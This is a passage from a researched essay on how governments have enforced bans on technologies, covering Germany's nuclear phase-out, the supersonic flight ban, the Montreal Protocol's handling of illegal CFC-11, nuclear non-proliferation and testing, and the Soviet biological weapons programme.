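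Germany ended an industry that had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity by withdrawing four companies' licences, and it then compensated the companies. Officials had seventeen reactors to watch, none of which could be hidden. German physicists kept their research reactors. Voters had elected governments that shortened the reactors' lives, lengthened them and shortened them again, so it is hard to say that the public could not undo the rule. France kept running reactors near the German border, and Germany kept trading electricity with it.

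### Supersonic airliners

In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner, with the government paying most of the development costs. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by producing 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise.

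Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in March 1971. The Senate voted 51 to 46, despite lobbying by President Nixon, the trade unions and Boeing, which was to build the aircraft. Boeing was free to continue with its own money but chose not to. Two years later the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land. Concorde, which the British and French governments had funded, could still fly across the Atlantic. The authority that runs New York's airports tried to keep Concorde out because of its take-off noise, but federal courts overruled the authority in 1977.

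The FAA needed hardly any new surveillance to enforce its ban on supersonic flight. Air traffic controllers already followed every airliner, and people below could hear a sonic boom. An airline that broke the rule risked a fine or the loss of its operating certificate. Companies could apply for permission to make test flights, and the armed forces were exempt.

The ban on overland supersonic flight lasted more than fifty years. It was probably easy to keep because supersonic travel made so little money. Concorde burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and only the national airlines of Britain and France bought it. The ban was partly responsible for the poor sales because it closed routes across America. But the Soviet Union, which had no such ban and faced no pressure from voters over noise, gained nothing by allowing overland flights. Its own supersonic airliner carried passengers for only about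 seven months, in 1977 and 1978.

Investors later regained interest in supersonic flight. In January 2025 an experimental jet built by Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, broke the sound barrier without an audible boom reaching the ground. The existing ban applied to supersonic speed regardless of noise. That June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with a noise standard. Boom had lobbied openly for the change and did not need to break the law to get it.

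### How the Montreal Protocol works

Opponents of the American airliner had also feared that its exhaust would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified a bigger threat from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam. CFCs survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. CFC producers disputed the science for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

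The treaty limits how much of each chemical a country may produce and consume. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can work out its total from the accounts of a few manufacturers and its customs records. The government doesn't need to know who owns a refrigerator, and people could keep the ones they had. As later amended, the treaty required richer countries to cut CFCs to a quarter of their 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, except for uses the members agree are essential. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person had until 2010.

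Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The result binds even the members who voted against it, and few treaties give the majority that much power. But a member can leave on a year's notice after its first four years, so the arrangement falls well short of a world government.

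*Article 4* restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also agreed to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and stop importing those from non-members, and to give no new subsidies or loans for exporting CFC-making equipment to them. A non-member could be exempted from these rules only by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits anyway. A country that has joined the treaty still counts as a non-member for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted.

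Under these rules, a country that defected for profit would have lost its foreign suppliers and its best customers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. Every country in the United Nations has now ratified the treaty. The tax havens Matthew Barnett cites prosper because money can still move between them and other countries. The treaty cut off the equivalent trade in CFCs, and nobody had to threaten an outsider with force. Such trade rules are coercive, though, and a poor country that relied on imported refrigerants had little choice.

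Since the early 1990s industrialised countries have also contributed to a Multilateral Fund that pays for developing countries to convert factories, train technicians and collect data. The treaty acknowledges that these countries' ability to comply will depend on this help. If one of them reports that it cannot stay within the limits because the money has not arrived, the other members must consider its case before they start proceedings against it.

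### When a country falls behind

Any member that doubts another's compliance can send its evidence to the treaty's secretariat. *Annex II* (1998), published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), gives the secretariat two weeks to forward the evidence to the country concerned. A committee of ten members then looks for a solution and makes recommendations to all the parties. Under UNEP's *Annex V*, the parties can offer assistance, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including the right to trade.

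For most of the treaty's history they relied on the first two. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) found that the committee tried to help countries comply and avoided assigning blame. The committee asked 16 countries that had persistently failed to report their data to come and explain. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data or sent it shortly before the meeting. A threat to withhold money from Mauritania worked almost immediately. In 1995 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Bulgaria and Poland admitted they would miss their deadlines. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus needed expensive projects to catch up, and an international fund agreed to pay if the committee approved each country's plan.

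Victor thought the committee had little direct influence except where compliance was fairly easy. Some countries had opposed a stronger procedure because they were unsure they could stay within the limits themselves.

In late 2025 the members suspended a country's trading rights for the first time, when they stopped trading HCFCs with North Korea. HCFCs are the less harmful chemicals that first replaced CFCs. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes the case. North Korea had exceeded its agreed limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024, after several cautions. It called the suspension wholly unacceptable and said its plan had depended on equipment and technology it never received. By July 2026 it had not reported its figures for 2025. The suspension may have little effect, because North Korea makes its own HCFCs and already trades very little.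 The reporting system works well elsewhere, and by the same date every member except Armenia had submitted its data for 2024.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

A black market appeared as soon as the rich countries began to run out of CFCs. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that used CFC-12. A federal tax had already made the chemical expensive, and legal production for the home market ended at the start of 1996, but factories in Russia, China and India could still make it cheaply. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to trade, or declared that a cargo was only passing through the country. In Miami in the mid-1990s, CFCs were reputedly the most valuable contraband after cocaine. The illegal trade worldwide was estimated at around 20,000 tonnes a year, about 2 per cent of annual world production before the treaty.

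American customs officers, environmental officials and prosecutors formed a joint task force, and courts sent some smugglers to prison. Officers searched shipping containers and checked importers' paperwork but left motorists alone. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that every country should license imports and exports of ozone-destroying chemicals, including used and recycled ones, which made false labels easier to catch. Richer countries then paid Russia to close its CFC factories, which it did by the end of 2000. American demand faded as the old cars wore out. Smuggling delayed the benefits of the ban but never came close to defeating it.

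### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Chinese factories later broke the ban on a larger scale, and scientists discovered it by measuring the air. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from remote stations around the world to show that the concentration of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mostly in insulating foam, fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

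The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, which pointed to a source in the north. In Hawaii's autumn air, CFC-11 now rose and fell with other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities, which it had not done before 2013. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for as much as half of the apparent increase. Old foam also releases CFC-11, but to explain the increase it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

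The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, looked for the buyers of CFC-11. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that the group's investigators bought samples online and found the chemical in mixtures that Chinese companies used to make rigid foam. The group suspected that regulation had created the demand. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began phasing out the HCFC that foam makers used as a substitute. The substitute became more expensive, so some foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11.

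Matt Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the location in 2019, using measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They combined these with weather data to simulate how the pollution had travelled, as they explain in Dialogue Earth. Emissions from eastern China, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces, were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody has traced the rest, partly because few stations cover Africa, South America and other parts of Asia.

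Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. In this case scientists did it from outside China, without sending an inspector or asking permission. But they took about five years to notice the breach, and from their measurements they could trace it to a region but not to a factory. Only the Chinese government could find the factories responsible and stop them.

### China's response

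At a treaty meeting in July 2018, Chinese delegates called the campaign group's accusations baseless. By November, Yang reports, China had acknowledged that its system for monitoring these chemicals was "extremely weak". The New York Times (2021) found that the government cracked down on the trade while still denying that there had ever been a serious problem.

The government described the crackdown in its *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which UNEP circulated to the other members. Officials inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. They demolished an illegal factory behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province and two more in disused industrial buildings in Henan. Ten chemical companies set up a hotline and offered informants 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

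The government also policed carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 companies in China produced it, as a by-product of other chemicals, which made it a chokepoint (an essential input with few suppliers). From June 2019 officials stayed at all 16 plants in two-week shifts to check where the carbon tetrachloride went, and the government ordered the companies to install meters that continuously measured output. Yang explains that this was easier than policing the foam makers, because they were numerous and mostly small, and inspectors had to test their mixtures to find CFC-11. Before 2018 inspectors had neither the equipment nor any reason to look.

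In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province convicted Qi Erming, a foam manufacturer who had bought 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11, in China's first criminal case of this kind. The court sentenced him to ten months in prison and fined him 50,000 yuan and his company 700,000 yuan, according to InforMEA, a United Nations collection of environmental law. China Daily reported that the court also confiscated more than 1.4 million yuan in profits.

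Global CFC-11 emissions fell quickly, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, some 18,000 fewer than the year before. Emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level. Most of the ozone layer's recovery is still on schedule, although foam containing the illegal CFC-11 will keep leaking it for decades.

The official account leaves much of the illegal production unexplained. Inspectors found about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 in the two Henan workshops, but scientists infer that illegal production worldwide was between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year. Qi alone had bought about twenty times what the inspectors found. Either the inspectors missed the main producers, or those producers shut down quietly once the search began. The fall in emissions is real, because scientists measured it independently of the Chinese government.

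The other members never formally blamed or punished China. Japan suggested that it might be difficult to keep paying into the Multilateral Fund at the same level if a recipient was still producing CFCs, and China had received more than any other country. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reported that a review of the treaty's response would include the fund, which could have led to financial penalties. The Environmental Investigation Agency called the treaty's enforcement system "not fit-for-purpose". The members have since put more money into detection, including $9.25 million for three pilot air-monitoring projects, according to UNEP.

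China is an authoritarian state, but this was not authoritarian enforcement in the sense used here. Officials watched chemical plants and foam factories and left the general population alone, apart from inviting tips. Qi was not tried by an independent court, but his sentence was light, and shorter than those American judges had given some CFC smugglers. Scientists everywhere remained free to study CFCs, and the treaty encourages research on alternatives. The main international pressure on China was embarrassment and the possible loss of money.

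### Did the companies lose much?

None of the halts to nuclear plants, supersonic airliners and CFCs took away the service that people were paying for. Chemical companies had large sums at stake in CFCs, but they could sell substitutes, and the phase-out has now lasted three decades in rich countries. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986, before the treaty existed, and later sold replacements that cost more than CFCs. Customers kept their refrigerators and air conditioners. Power companies that gave up on reactors could burn coal or gas, and airlines kept flying slower aircraft.

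The Chinese foam makers complied while the legal substitute was cheap, but some went back to CFC-11 when the substitute's price rose, even though the treaty had not weakened. If a halted technology had no good substitute, every producer would have a similar temptation from the first day, and enforcers would probably need inspectors and meters much sooner than they did under the ozone treaty.

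## How much coercion has it taken to limit nuclear weapons?

Companies that gave up CFCs could sell substitutes, but nuclear weapons have no substitute. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. Inspections, alliances and the threat of losing American support probably explain most of the difference, but governments have also bombed reactors, killed scientists and invaded Iraq in the name of stopping the bomb.

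The earliest plan, the Baruch Plan, would have set up something close to a world government for nuclear technology. The United States proposed in 1946 that an international authority control uranium and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, a weaker treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

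### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check. In return, members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members have long complained that the five neglect this promise.

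India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise with safeguards that resemble a financial audit. Each country keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the agency. For each part of a plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they count, weigh and measure there. Small discrepancies are normal where workers handle powders and liquids, so the agency calculates whether measurement error could explain the gap. It aims to notice the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 8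 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share.

Between visits, cameras record what happens around the material, and seals reveal whether anyone has opened a container. According to NTI, a nuclear security group, inspectors also compare each plant with the design the state submitted, and can ask for a special inspection if they think the state has told them too little. They visit most often where the material could go into a bomb fastest, and normally check highly enriched uranium every month.

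The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. In 2023 its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about eleven days per site. The agency has fewer than 300 inspectors and spends around €160 million a year on safeguards, roughly one-thirtieth of what New York City spends on its police.

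Nuclear inspectors can't arrest anyone or enter a site by force, and most people will never meet one. If a state refuses to let inspectors in, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a response. The system therefore uses little coercion against citizens or governments, and a determined government can defy it.

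### Programmes that governments abandoned

Roughly thirty states have explored building a nuclear bomb, about seventeen made a serious attempt and ten succeeded, though political scientists' counts depend on what they treat as a programme. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who studied the reasons for the decline.

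Countries that gave up nuclear weapons programs did so for different reasons. Sweden worked towards a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, then gave up after a long public argument that split the governing party. Its generals wanted the money for other weapons, and many officials expected American help in a war. Argentina and Brazil, rivals under military rule, ended their secret work after civilians took power, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other. South Africa, the only country to have built its own bombs and then given them all up, dismantled its six around 1990, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending.

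Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, after years of sanctions and months of secret talks. Western agents had recently seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and the invasion of Iraq earlier that year may also have frightened its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. In 2011 rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew and killed him. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its weapons, so using force against a country that had disarmed may have made it harder to persuade other countries to disarm.

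American threats mattered more in South Korea and Taiwan, which were both dictatorships under American protection. South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. In 1975 and 1976 American officials warned that this would endanger support for its power reactors and the wider alliance, and South Korea cancelled the order. Taiwan stopped its weapons work for good in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist fled to the United States with details of the program and American officials insisted that Taiwan close a reactor.

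Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work best as a threat. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions on countries seeking the bomb a credible threat. Since then, sanctions have rarely stopped a programme that was already under way, but leaders who depended on the United States for trade or protection could foresee the harm and did not start one. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so sanctions look ineffective if we count only the cases where they were imposed. Miller tested this argument with global statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new collection of American sanctions cases, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

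A programme that never began is hard to study, and countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, which gives them less need for a bomb of their own. Statistics alone can't easily separate the effect of that protection from the effect of possible sanctions. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases help because in both an American threat came shortly before the government changed course. Julia MacDonald, discussing Miller's later book in ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, found its emphasis on sanctions convincing. Miller worries that sanctions are becoming less effective. Miller (2019) advised American policymakers to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful when a country agrees to a bargain.

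Sanctions can hurt many people who have no say in the policy. From 1990 the United Nations cut off nearly all trade with Iraq, and ordinary Iraqis became much poorer while Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003. The embargo was not authoritarian in the sense used here, because it didn't require anyone to watch ordinary Iraqis, but they couldn't challenge it in court or vote to end it.

### Attacks on nuclear sites

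*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A later survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann), counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had other causes. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) found only two peacetime attacks, both by Israel.

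Governments came close to attacking nuclear programs more often than they attacked them. Kennedy considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs into China, or even using small nuclear weapons against its facilities. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. American officials were ready to risk war with North Korea in 1994. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments attacked mainly because they believed the other country might use a bomb, and that fear of retaliation or condemnation did little to stop them. Fuhrmann's case histories fit this less well, since the United States spared China and North Korea partly because it judged the military consequences too severe. The countries without nuclear weapons that were attacked were all non-democracies, although the democracies Britain, France, India and Australia had also built or considered the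 bomb.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for research, and it was under IAEA safeguards. Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid started the weapons programme it was meant to prevent. Before 1981 some Iraqi officials wanted the option of a bomb, but the state had no serious, organised effort to build one, and the reactor was poorly suited to the purpose. Within months of the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead secret work on enriching uranium. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

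The raid did force Iraq onto a slower technical path, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme again, as Fuhrmann and Kreps note. So it probably delayed the programme somewhat, while making Iraq's leaders want the bomb more and hide the work better. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed others it didn't know about. Inspectors with sweeping powers from the Security Council then found the programme and dismantled it. Iraq had hidden much of the work from the IAEA, partly in buildings near those that inspectors regularly visited. In 1997 the agency therefore introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors see more places at short notice, and about 140 states now apply it.

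Israel's second raid, in September 2007, destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had turned down a request for the United States to bomb it. Few governments condemned the attack, and Syria bulldozed the site to hide what had been there. No one has shown that Syria tried again, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, which made their programmes much easier to set back.

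The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was by far the deadliest use of force that governments justified partly by the need to stop nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors had returned in November 2002, and by March they had reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway. American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion. The war shows that powerful governments may refuse to believe verification, but it is not evidence that stopping Iraq's programme required an invasion, because the earlier inspections had worked.

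### Iran since 2025

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment and accept unusually close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors reported that Iran kept to the main limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, and the following year Iran began to exceed the limits.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the twelve-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at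 IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Israel also killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in that campaign, some of them at home. It had almost certainly killed others since 2010. Killing people for their work without a trial is authoritarian enforcement in the sense used here, even when an elected government orders it. Few other attempts to restrict a technology have gone this far.

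The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killed its supreme leader and started a much larger war. They hit nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). American leaders also spoke of changing the regime, so only part of this war counts as enforcing a limit on nuclear weapons. Estimates of the dead in Iran alone run from about 3,400 to more than 7,600. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a June memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. The ceasefire broke down in July. Trump had earlier said he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer", but in November he said he didn't need a deal. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran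 Talks* (2026) argues that the war did not destroy Iran's nuclear programme.

At the last count, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons, and the head of the IAEA has said this could be enough for ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check the stockpile since June 2025, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Inspectors were back at many undamaged sites by November 2025 (IAEA, 2025), but in the last quarter before November 2026 they visited only the Bushehr power station. They don't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, but they have noticed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels nearby, where Iran probably keeps the uranium.

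The IAEA (2025) insists that Iran cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances. Iran answers that it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb it. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of Iran's parliament have debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, after members quarrelled over whether the text should fault Iran or condemn the attacks on it.

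The bombing removed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, but it also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that strikes would work, because Iran had scattered its facilities, might have secret ones and could rebuild. It is too early to tell whether Iran will respond as Iraq did after 1981. But the 2015 agreement had kept the uranium stock small and under constant inspection without killing anyone, and Iran exceeded the agreement's limits only after the United States had left.

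### Stopping nuclear tests

The moratorium on nuclear tests that Matthew Barnett cites as the forerunner of a treaty collapsed before the treaty was signed. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, with no signed agreement and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume, but it did not do so at once. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. It must have been preparing for months. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

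Two enemies kept a purely voluntary halt to nuclear testing for almost three years. It ended when one of them saw more to gain from testing, and the other could respond only by testing too.

In 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the others' territory, mainly by their fallout, flashes and sound. The treaty left out underground tests because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered at most three. The members have kept the atmospheric ban for more than sixty years, but they moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974, after Australia and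 New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, and China stopped in 1980.

Seismologists meanwhile learned to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. A bomb pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two masses of rock slip past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. By 1996 governments were confident enough in this method to agree on a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors, and more than twenty of the network's stations detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although that explosion was less than a tenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

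The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests still has no legal force, because eight of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Even so, the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, and only North Korea is known to have tested since 1998. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered new tests, but his energy secretary said the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions. The big powers now have less reason to test, since they have data from hundreds of explosions and can simulate new ones on computers. Still, they have refrained for about thirty years even though the only penalty for testing was the likelihood that their rivals would test too.

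### Secrecy at home

The United States has restricted ideas as well as materials to control nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government control of almost everything nuclear, and a 1954 revision is still in force. Information about how to design a nuclear weapon or produce its fuel is secret under the Act from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The law makes no exception for people who never worked for the government, so a physicist who designed a bomb at home from textbooks would arguably be holding state secrets. Anyone who reveals such information to harm the country can go to prison for life.

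People who work with nuclear secrets need a security clearance, and investigators look into their finances, friends and past before they get one. The system has punished people for their opinions. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs, lost his clearance in 1954 after a hearing in which the government withheld documents from his lawyers and used recordings of his private conversations. His left-wing past and his doubts about the hydrogen bomb both counted against him. The government annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.

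The harshest penalty came under an older law against espionage. In 1953 the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. They had a jury trial and several appeals, so the case was not authoritarian in the sense used here, though many historians think Ethel's part was too small to justify the sentence.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* tested the law on born secrets. Its writer Howard Morland had worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, interviews and tours of factories. The government asked a federal court to stop the article. The judge agreed, reasoning that a mistaken ban would limit free speech for a while but a mistaken publication might contribute to a nuclear war. The ban lasted about six months. That September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur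 with much the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article, nobody went to prison, and no higher court has decided whether the law is constitutional.

Secrecy has not delayed capable states for long. Hatz cites Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies got past the American bomb project's security, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years after the first American one. In the 1960s a government laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb, and they produced a workable design in less than three years. But they could not have made the plutonium for it. That is the main reason inspectors can protect the treaty by watching a limited number of sites, even though ideas about bomb design circulate fairly freely.

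### Would more plutonium have needed a police state?

In the 1970s some critics argued that the spread of nuclear technology itself would destroy civil liberties. At the time, governments expected power companies to extract plutonium from used fuel and burn it in a new generation of reactors. Thousands of plutonium shipments a year might have crossed the country, and a few kilograms from any of them could have made a bomb.

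Russell Ayres warned in *Policing Plutonium* (1975) that no democracy could tolerate the theft of even a little plutonium. The police would therefore want to find thieves before they acted, by vetting workers, tapping telephones and planting informers in political groups. After a theft, they might search whole neighbourhoods without warrants. The Austrian journalist Robert Jungk made a similar case in *The Nuclear State*, first published in German in 1977. He had a recent example in Klaus Traube, a manager in the nuclear industry. West German intelligence agents had broken into Traube's home and hidden a microphone because they suspected him of links with terrorists. Traube was innocent, and the minister responsible resigned in 1978.

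Ayres and Jungk reasoned much as Bostrom later did about an easily made bomb, but they concluded that the state should restrict the technology early, while refusing licences to a few companies would still be enough. President Carter halted commercial plutonium extraction in the United States in 1977, mainly to discourage other countries from extracting plutonium too. President Reagan lifted the halt in 1981, but by then the business no longer looked profitable and no company restarted it.

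France has used recycled plutonium in its power stations since 1987. It protects the material with armed escorts, guarded sites and background checks on staff, and it has remained a democracy with independent courts. The most alarming version of the prediction was therefore wrong for a plutonium industry with only a few main plants, but no country built the vast industry that Ayres had in mind.

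## What did inspections change in the bans on chemical and biological weapons?

Chemical and biological weapons are made with much more ordinary things than plutonium. A raw material for mustard gas also goes into ballpoint ink, and a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow anthrax too. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, but only the chemical ban included inspections.

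### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins for hostile use. The Soviet Union would not let foreigners inspect its laboratories, and Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they doubted that germs were much use in war. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

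Soviet leaders decided to expand their biological weapons programme at about the time they signed the ban. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of that decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov saw that Soviet biology was falling behind in genetic engineering, and probably concluded that military money was the quickest way to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the party would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the remark may be apocryphal. The Soviet documents are still secret, so Zilinskas relies largely on scientists from the civilian side of the programme. While Paul Berg and his colleagues were pausing some recombinant DNA experiments for fear of an accident, the Soviet government was preparing to use the same methods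 to make better weapons.

*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories in the Soviet biological weapons program. They worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug enterprise. According to Chas (2022), they developed virulent strains of smallpox and mass-produced the virus. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official, later put the program's workforce at about 60,000.

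Other governments had a strong hint of the Soviet weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no outsider could go and check. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated. Alibekov, who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped their own programme, a suspicion that inspectors could have tested.

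In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Pasechnik had told them where to look, and they saw fermenters far larger than civilian research needed and a chamber for testing explosions, although their hosts denied everything. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreigners, and under President Putin officials have again described the Soviet work as purely defensive. Zilinskas thinks parts of the programme survive.

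Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system for the biological weapons treaty. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose companies' secrets and American defence research. The treaty still has only a few administrative staff.

### What chemical companies must reveal

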